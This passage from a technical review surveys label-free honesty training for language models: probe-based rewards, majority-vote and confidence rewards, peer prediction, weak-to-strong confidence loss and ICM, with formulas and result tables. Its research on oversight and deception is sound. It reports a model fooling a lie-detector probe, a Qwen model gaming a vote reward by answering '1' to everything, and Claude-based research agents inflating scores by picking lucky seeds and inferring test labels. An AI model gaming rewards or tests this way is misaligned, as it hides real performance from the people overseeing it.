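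Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, questions whether probes deserve special protection from use in training. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow proxies based on answers but forbid those based on activations. Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as fooling it is harder than behaving well. Nanda adds that interpretability is still unproven as a final test, since he trusts no existing lie detector.

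This could explain why the results differ so much. In Goodfire's experiment, the model could usually earn a high reward by correcting an error or admitting uncertainty, which are both fairly easy to learn. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, undetected lies earned a higher reward than the truth. The review makes a similar comparison, and reports that all four models Taufeeque and colleagues studied behaved honestly when the penalties for triggering the detector and for drifting from the original model were high enough.

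Freezing the probe and the model it reads prevents one kind of failure, in which the model's activations change until the probe misreads them. But the policy can still find text that the frozen model misjudges, as GPT-2 XL's fragments showed. Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model trains, because this could push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read. He thinks a new probe would probably still work on a model trained against a frozen one, but calls this an open question.

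The review's main condition is that some other measures of honesty are kept out of training and don't share the weaknesses of the one used as a reward. A developer could use one probe for the reward and reserve others, fitted to different data and layers, for testing. It is still uncertain how independent such probes are.

Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward training of language models, but describes a possible exception. If a system kept its beliefs and desires in separate parts, a detector could read the beliefs while the reward changed only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the detector reads. Current language models don't separate the two cleanly. Byrnes also notes that the reward could still reinforce an undetected deception that the system happened to try.

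These arguments are less reassuring for a consistency loss added directly to the training objective. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms treat the reward as a number attached to an answer and do not calculate how each activation should change to improve the probe's score. Training with an auxiliary loss on the model's own activations does calculate this, so it can lower the loss by changing the activations even if the answers stay the same.

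## Training a model on its own confidence

A simple way to estimate whether a model knows something is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. A model that gives the same birth year in 19 of 20 attempts probably learned the date somewhere, while one that gives eight different years is guessing. A reward based on this agreement needs no labels and, unlike a reward read from activations ("Using a truth probe as the training reward"), no access to the model's internals.

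### Preferring texts the model is sure about

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used agreement to reduce errors in short biographies and answers to medical questions. They worked with Llama-1-7b and Llama-2-7b, both small and now old. Their method has five steps:

1. Llama-1-7b writes ten biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
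2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims and turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. Llama-1-7b answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match.
4. The share of answers in the largest group is the score for that claim, and the average over all claims is the score for the text.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring text in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

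Take two biographies of the cellist, with invented confidences:

| Claim in biography A | Confidence | Claim in biography B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the cello | 1.00 | Plays the cello | 1.00 |
| Born in 1955 | 0.70 | First concert at age six | 0.35 |
| Born in France | 0.85 | First album in 1979 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.85** | **Average** | **0.55** |

Training would favour A. But A would get the same score if it gave the birth year as 1953, because the score measures how well the model's answers to the question agree with each other, whichever answer the biography contains. The method therefore mostly teaches a model to write about things it is sure of, and only indirectly to get a particular fact right.

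Tian and colleagues also tried a second score, the sum of the squared shares. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This is the probability that a randomly drawn answer is right if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 70% of the time are right 70% of the time.

The last step uses DPO, the algorithm that Cundy and Gleave also applied to pairs of replies. For a preferred text A and a rejected text B, its loss is

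−ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])

where π and π₀ are again the current and original models' probabilities, σ is the same squashing function as before, and β is a constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β set to 1, making A half as likely again and B half as likely lowers the loss to 0.29.

For comparison, the researchers trained other models on pairs ranked by FactScore, an automatic checker that looks up each claim in Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong or, for medical questions, wrong or irrelevant. "Before" means after ordinary finetuning on the sampled texts but before training on the ranked pairs.

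| Model and task | Before | Trained on confidence | Trained on Wikipedia checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 30.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama-1, medical | 40.0% | 33.2% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 31.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama-2, medical | 37.3% | 29.4% | 19.1% |

Training on confidence did as well as training on Wikipedia checks only in the first row, partly because the model wrote less. The number of correct claims per biography fell from 13.5 to 9.7, whereas training on Wikipedia checks raised it to 14.5. On medical questions, training on confidence raised the number of correct claims for both models. The confidences came from Llama-1-7b in every experiment, so Llama-2 was trained on an older model's confidence rather than its own.

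The comparison somewhat favours the Wikipedia version, because FactScore also graded the results. In the paper's first version (2023), Tian and colleagues also had people check the Llama-1 biographies, but only for the Wikipedia version. The share of claims rated correct rose from 58.2% to 84.6%.

The gains were smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained with human feedback. Training on confidence lowered the number of wrong claims per biography from 6.3 to 5.0, but raised the number per medical answer from 6.7 to 7.2. Tian and colleagues tested only the Wikipedia version to see whether training on one task helps with the other, and it gained about two percentage points in each direction.

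### Finetuning on what a model believes

If confidence is a good guide, a model might learn more from claims it believes than from claims known to be true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares these two kinds of training data for biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. The researchers used LoRA to finetune 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2, either on Wikipedia text or on text each model had written itself.

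The researchers split the model's own texts into claims and filtered them in one of two ways. One filter kept the claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. The other kept the claims that a probe on the model's middle-layer activations classified as true, which the researchers treat as the model's beliefs. Another language model then joined the remaining claims into new training texts, or substituted a refusal if none remained. Every version of a text had the same number of claims, so that a stricter filter could not do better just by producing shorter texts.

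The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported when the finetuned models wrote about new people, plots and terms, averaged here over the three models:

| Finetuning data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| Wikipedia text | 41.3 | 27.2 | 49.9 |
| Own claims, chosen at random | 46.3 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
| Own claims that Wikipedia supports | 62.6 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
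| Own claims that the probe accepts | 68.2 | 60.8 | 64.9 |

The claims the probe accepted were less accurate than those that passed the Wikipedia filter, yet training on them produced more accurate models. The researchers suggest that training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. In support of this, the probe's advantage was generally largest for people and topics that rarely appear in a large sample of web text. Claims accepted only by the probe also tended to be shorter and less detailed, which may also have helped because vague claims are easier to get right.

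The gain in accuracy came with a large loss of detail. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the share of prompts it refused rose from 1% to 29%. Each biography had roughly 8 correct claims instead of 19, and 2 or 3 unsupported ones instead of 44. Shorter texts explain some of the gain in accuracy, since training on randomly chosen claims also improved it.

The gains partly carried over to other subjects. Mistral's accuracy on plots was 13.6% before finetuning, 59.7% after finetuning on biographies and 70.9% after finetuning on plots. Finetuning on plots raised its accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 68.6%, but the model then refused 45% of the prompts. Llama-2's accuracy on plots fell from 47.4% to 46.4% after finetuning on medical terms.

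The method also needs labels. The researchers trained the probe on claims about 151 to 250 separate people, plots or terms, using labels from the same Wikipedia checker that graded the final models. The probe may therefore have learned which of the model's claims tend to pass the checker, which is close to what the model believes but not quite the same.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Both of these methods score the training texts once, before training starts. Reinforcement learning can instead score a model's answers during training. The model answers each question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0.

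Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the training sets, rewarding answers that matched the vote worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

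On DAPO, the hardest and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by "1". This is a degenerate solution, because answering "1" every time is perfectly consistent. The model had also drifted far from its original behaviour, and the very weak KL penalty did not prevent this.

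Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training budget:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks, which requires a small labelled test set. One percent of DAPO was enough.
- Take the votes from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing the target.
- Train only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agree most. This requires no labels, and it did about as well as training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

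The third remedy may only delay the problem. The reward on these easier problems soon reached about 0.9, which left little signal for learning anything, including how to cheat. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, likewise collapsed on DAPO but not on the easier third.

Even without a collapse, training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether or not that answer is right, according to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025). If a model answers "12" 60% of the time and "15" 40% of the time, training moves it towards always answering "12". If the right answer is 15, the model loses a correct answer it used to give 40% of the time.

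*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found this "sharpening" with every reward it studied that comes only from the model itself, including majority votes and rewards for being certain about each token. In every case, performance rose and then fell. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on engineering choices. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained on a few dozen problems soon agrees with itself on each one, and then the reward no longer changes the model.

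The choice of model matters too, and much of the early success came from the Qwen family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen with Llama when labels were few, noisy or replaced by the model's own judgments. Qwen models improved on new maths and science problems under all three conditions. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, quickly reached a high training reward but learned little that carried over to new problems. The successes and failures differed in whether the model's written reasoning supported its answer. Llama-3.2-3B succeeded under all three conditions after more pretraining on maths and finetuning on worked reasoning, so the difference seems to lie in what a model has already learned.

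### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on majority votes can correct a model's wrong majority answers, which is odd if votes only reinforce what the model already tends to say. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on hard problems it had not trained on. The original model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the trained model's most common answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

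Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once, all of which change the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

A larger batch shrinks the errors from wrong labels relative to the useful part of the update, but only if those errors point in different directions. Suppose a batch has 100 questions, 20 of them with wrong labels, and each wrong label pushes the weights one unit away from the correct update. If the 20 directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about √20, or 4.5 units. If they are all the same, the pushes add up to 20 units. In a batch ten times as large, the useful part of the update grows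 tenfold. Unrelated errors grow only to about 14 units, while shared errors also grow tenfold, to 200.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by adding errors to correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means both updates point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The estimates are corrected for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.

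| Errors added to the labels | About 10% wrong | About 20% wrong | About 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| By a rule based on the answer's length | 0.77 | 0.29 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the labels were wrong at random, the update was weaker but still pointed in the right direction. When the same number of errors followed a single rule, the update pointed slightly in the wrong direction. Majority-vote labels behaved like labels with random errors, with a cosine of about 1 on all five models tested.

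Correct labels still gave better results. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for correct labels. Most of the gain from training on votes therefore came from the model learning to give its most common answer every time. Wilson and colleagues also found that fixed votes from the original model gave a much weaker training signal than fresh ones, which is hard to reconcile with Shafayat and colleagues' finding that fixed votes work about as well and are safer.

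Maths suits this method because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, and the mistakes on one problem usually have little to do with those on another. This is less true of common misconceptions. A model that has read a lot of folklore may say in 18 of 20 attempts that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and may be just as sure about black cats and the number 13. Majority voting would select each of these answers, and together they would push the model towards repeating what people say. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model can be right about 90% of the claims it is 90% sure of while the other 10% are mostly superstitions. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on questions about common misconceptions, but their experiments covered only maths.

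The same concern applies to Tian and colleagues' method, which would score the mirror claim 0.9 and rank a text containing it above one containing a true claim the model is less sure of. A stronger model's confidence can also reduce the effect of a weaker model's mistaken labels ("The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training"), but this too helps only where the stronger model's confidence is justified.

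### Predicting other models' answers

A vote counts only whether answers match, so it can't judge an explanation or an essay. Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

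score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

where the source is the participant being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores.

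The method's formal guarantee assumes that each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect a higher score by changing its strategy while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

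Real models don't all share the same beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues proved a second version for a slight variant of the method. The participants' and experts' beliefs may differ if they are independent draws from the same population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then nearly the best strategy, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

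[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

Here ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how informative one answer can be about another, and L₀ limits how far two models' probabilities can differ. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the formula can't be used to support its results.

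For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

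The same training changed the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model very little. It seems to have undone a habit of deception that the researchers had just created, without making the model more truthful than it was originally. It may also have mattered that three of the four participants were honest. In a separate test with four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher. The formal guarantee doesn't cover participants that lie together, because it applies only to one participant changing its strategy at a time.

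Small experts did better in other tests as well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer for itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer then does more damage to its predictions and gets a lower score. (Others have used how well labels predict one another to choose labels for a whole dataset; see "Finetuning on labels chosen for coherence".)

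Peer prediction also has trouble with shared misconceptions. Its guarantee concerns honesty, so a participant that believes a superstition is supposed to report it. If most of the other participants believe it too, repeating it may well help the expert predict their answers, and a participant that knows better could score lower for saying so. The correlation across topics between average score and average accuracy varied widely by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

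## The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

A model's confidence can also limit the damage when some training labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by adding a label-free term to the ordinary finetuning loss, on models as large as GPT-4. Unlike CCS, which Collin Burns also developed, this training changed the language model itself.

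### Small models as stand-ins for people

The experiment is an analogy for people supervising a system more capable than they are. For each task, the researchers took three steps:

1. They finetuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data, and had it label the other half.
2. They finetuned a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They finetuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best accuracy it could be expected to reach (the ceiling).

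They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 12/30, or 40%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0. The researchers hoped for a higher score because a large pretrained model may already represent the right answers, so it may need the labels only to learn which question to answer.

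The models came from the GPT-4 family, had only been pretrained, and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. For the language tasks, the researchers replaced each model's final layer with one that had two outputs. The student therefore classified examples and wrote no text, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it would have become more truthful in conversation.

### How the term resists wrong labels

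Let p be the probability that the student gives to "true", and let p̂ be the same prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(p, weak label) + α × CE(p, p̂)

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and α sets the weight of the student's own opinion. This is the same as training towards a single target, (1 − α) × weak label + α × p̂. The network produces p from a score called a logit, and the gradient of cross-entropy on the logit is simply p minus the target. A positive gradient makes training lower p.

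Suppose the weak label is "false" (0) and the student gives "true" a probability of 0.8, so p̂ is 1. The target is then α, and the gradient is 0.8 − α. When α is 0, the gradient is 0.8 and pushes the student hard towards the supervisor's answer. The gradient falls to 0.3 when α is 0.5, and to 0.05 when α is 0.75. If the weak label is "true" instead, the gradient is −0.2 for any α, so the confidence term matters only where the weak label and p̂ disagree.

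The supervisor's labels were probabilities. If the supervisor had assigned "true" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0, the target at α = 0.75 would be 0.825, and training would make the student slightly more confident in its disagreement.

The arithmetic is the same when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the term favours correct answers on balance only if the student is already more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The gradual increase presumably gave the students time to learn the task first.

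A student could also make the second term small by confidently answering "true" every time. To prevent this, the researchers rounded predictions so that exactly half of each batch counted as "true". This relies on knowing that half of the right answers are "true", and it works only when there are few possible answers. The rounding made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few. Simpler terms that only rewarded probabilities far from 0.5 generally did worse, and gave negative results without this balancing.

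The confidence loss rewards decisiveness, like the confidence term in CCS, and doesn't compare answers to related questions, so strictly speaking it isn't a consistency loss. Burns and colleagues also tried a consistency loss, in which the student rephrased each input and was penalized if its prediction changed. They found no improvement on the datasets they selected. They had not tuned the method carefully, but this experiment tests the original proposal more directly than the confidence loss does.

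### Results by task

The researchers used 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the data that trained ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer. No single method worked best on all three:

| Task | PGR from finetuning on weak labels alone | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
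| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Unsupervised finetuning on the conversations |

On the language datasets, the benefit of the confidence loss depended on the difference in size between the supervisor and the student. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It also had no benefit, or made results worse, on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

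The gains seem to come from students copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Students trained only on weak labels often improved at first, then got worse as they learned those mistakes. For large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping when true accuracy peaked, which requires correct labels, added about 15 points of PGR compared with stopping based on agreement with the weak labels. With the confidence loss, it added only about 5 points, so there was less overfitting to avoid. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

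### Changing what the final layer can read

For reward modelling, the researchers first finetuned the student to predict the conversations and all the candidate replies, including those that people had ranked worst. This needs no preference labels, but it may make the difference between good and bad replies stand out more in the model's activations. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Some replies came from people or stronger models, which may have given the student help that would not be available for superhuman tasks.

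They also tested how much of the right answer a linear probe could read from the activations just before the final layer. The table gives average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuning the whole model, correct labels | 82% |

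Finetuning on flawed labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full finetuning. It evidently changed the activations so that the right answer was easier to read from them, which training only the final layer cannot do ("Updating only the final layer"). The researchers also found no improvement from other ways of limiting the changes, such as using LoRA or fitting a probe before finetuning all the layers.

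### Where the analogy breaks down

The student still had a weak label for every example, and each supervisor had been trained on correct labels. The experiment therefore shows what a confidence loss can add to unreliable labels, but provides little evidence about training without labels. If α were 1, the student would only become more certain of its existing predictions.

People's mistakes may also be much easier to copy than a small model's, because a model pretrained on human text has had a lot of practice predicting what people think. None of these students had been trained to predict small models, and the larger students copied fewer errors even without the confidence loss. To see what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct" or "incorrect", followed by a request for the student's view. Average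 PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In much the same way, the CCS probes picked up Alice's stated opinion.

Even when the number of wrong labels stays the same, how well students recover depends on the kind of mistake. When the researchers flipped labels at random, students recovered well because there was no pattern to learn. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students quickly learned the errors. Majority voting is also more vulnerable to mistakes that follow a pattern than to random ones.

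Another concern is that GPT-4 had probably seen questions like these, with human answers, during pretraining. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as finetuning on many tasks, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to bring out. Superhuman knowledge might not be as easy to bring out. As a partial check, the researchers used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a newer vision model pretrained without labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%.

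### Whether the term has held up

Later tests have found a smaller and less reliable benefit, though their students had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama-3-8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference, and the confidence loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of them. But the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another), so the confidence loss probably trailed by fairly large margins on the other datasets. OpenAI's own results also show little effect at similar model sizes.

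Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the two losses on Qwen-14B with two different supervisors:

| Supervisor and dataset | PGR, plain finetuning | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions (SciQ) | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 3.9% | −10.8% |
| GPT-2, commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% |
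| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% |

The confidence term helped in four of the six cases. On BoolQ with GPT-2, the student scored 62.2% with the term, below its supervisor's 64.9%. Plain finetuning had brought that student to only 65.9%, so its own predictions were hardly better than the supervisor's labels, and reinforcing them could do little to help. Evidently, a student much larger than its supervisor may not benefit from the term if it doesn't do well on the task.

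*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the confidence term on GPT-2 family models that judged which of two replies was less harmful. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a modest improvement from the term and recommends changing the main loss instead. When the weak label is 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy pulls a student's prediction of 0.8 towards 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction, does not pull the prediction either way, so the student learns mainly from labels the supervisor was sure about. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the ordinary loss in 10 of 12 settings, and it kept its advantage when the researchers added the confidence term to both.

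Theory gives the idea some support. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive conditions under which a student outperforms its teacher, and find that this is more likely when the student's predictions are more decisive. But decisiveness can't remove a bias that the labels share. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a simplified statistical setting, that fitting a mixture of two biased sources does not generally lead to the truth, however much data there is. The confidence loss also mixes two imperfect sources, although the proof concerns a different mixture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict that a well-pretrained student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by its supervisor's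 bias.

The overlap between the two models' errors is therefore important. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, all with the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less similar to their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. Part of the gain came from knowledge the students had lacked. On questions that the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Among 130 other models, the more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes, which could reduce the gains from this kind of training in future.

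### From confidence to choosing labels

The confidence loss gives the student's opinion the same weight on every example. Much of the newer research instead tries to decide which weak labels to trust. Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it knew the answer to a question, and used its own answer when it probably did. This beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons, but it needed correct labels from another dataset. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal representations to predict whether each label is correct. Training only on the labels predicted to be correct often works as well as training on correct labels.

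AI agents developed the closest successor to a consistency loss. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve PGR on a dataset of preferences between chat replies, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

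One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used label-free consistency twice. It fitted a CCS probe to the student's activations and gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with the probe. After finetuning on these, it made small random changes to the student's LoRA weights and moved towards those that raised the average of

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p₁ is the probability that the first reply is better, and p₂ is the probability that the second reply is better when their order is swapped. The left-hand factor is 1 when p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, and the right-hand factor is 1 when the student is certain. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.2, the left-hand factor is 0.9. The weak labels still determined which direction of the probe meant "better". The score of 0.93 is for the whole procedure, including an average over 16 trained models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

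The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some picked random seeds that happened to score well, and some worked out test labels from changes in the score, so the PGR figures may be too high. Another of the agents' methods had a PGR of 0.78. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

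## Finetuning on labels chosen for coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which needs no supplied labels, unlike methods that decide which labels to trust. ICM searches for the set of true-or-false labels that is most coherent as a whole according to a pretrained model, then finetunes the model on that set. Deductive closure training also chooses labels before finetuning, but it considers one seed statement and its related statements at a time, while ICM labels a whole dataset together.

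### Scoring a set of labels

ICM mainly looks for mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. A program puts every other example and its label into the prompt, reads off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label, and repeats this for each example. For N examples x with labels y, it then adds up the logarithms:

M = Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other N − 1 examples and their labels)

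M is 0 if the model predicts every label with certainty, and it becomes more negative as the labels get harder to predict. Seeing some of the labels should help the model predict the rest if they follow a single concept it understands, such as truth, but not if they are haphazard.

The score also subtracts I, a count of logical contradictions among the labels:

U = α × M − I

where α is a constant. The logical rules are simple. Two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A.

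The table compares four ways of labelling the claims "Whales are mammals", "Whales are not mammals", "Spiders are insects" and "Spiders are not insects", in that order, with α set to 10. Exactly one claim about each animal is true. The probabilities are invented, and the term I counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels | What the labels follow | Probability of each label, given the others | M | I | U |
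|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, false, true | The facts | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −4.2 |
| True, false, true, false | Whether the claim lacks the word "not" | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −14.3 |
| False, true, true, false | The facts, reversed | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −20.4 |
| True, true, true, true | Nothing | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −6.1 |

The correct labels score highest. Labeling everything true would score highest if contradictions weren't penalized, because identical labels are very easy to continue. The other three sets of labels contain no contradictions, so logic can't distinguish between them. ICM picks the correct labels only because they are the easiest of the three for the model to predict, and it would pick the "not" pattern if that were easier.

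Wen and colleagues start with α at 50. At that value, labelling everything true would score −14.3, higher than the −21.1 for the correct labels. A large α therefore weakens the logical rules. They found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and their search also tries to repair them directly.

### How the search works

A dataset of 2,560 examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM builds up a good set gradually:

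1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the current labels.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the best one, provided that this raises the score.
4. It keeps the result if the score is higher than before step 2. If the score fell by d, it keeps the result with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines.

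Suppose the program has labelled "Whales are mammals" and, wrongly, "Spiders are insects" as true, and that each label has a probability of 0.7 given the other. With α at 10, the score is 10 × 2 × ln 0.7, or −7.1. The program now picks "Spiders are not insects", and the model labels it true, which contradicts the earlier label. Keeping the old label and rejecting the new claim gives −10.7 if each of the three labels has a probability of 0.7. Accepting the new claim and changing the old label gives −3.2 if each has a probability of 0.9. The program chooses the second option because its score is higher, and this corrects the wrong starting label.

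The search sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, a technique from simulated annealing that helps it escape from poor sets of labels. It keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps.

The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Ordinary supervised finetuning then trains the model to reproduce the chosen labels, so consistency affects the weights only through the choice of labels. This removes one danger of an auxiliary loss, that training will rearrange the activations to satisfy the consistency measure. But finetuning also trains the model to reproduce any mistakes in the labels, and its loss doesn't penalise the model for contradicting itself on new questions.

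### Results on standard tests

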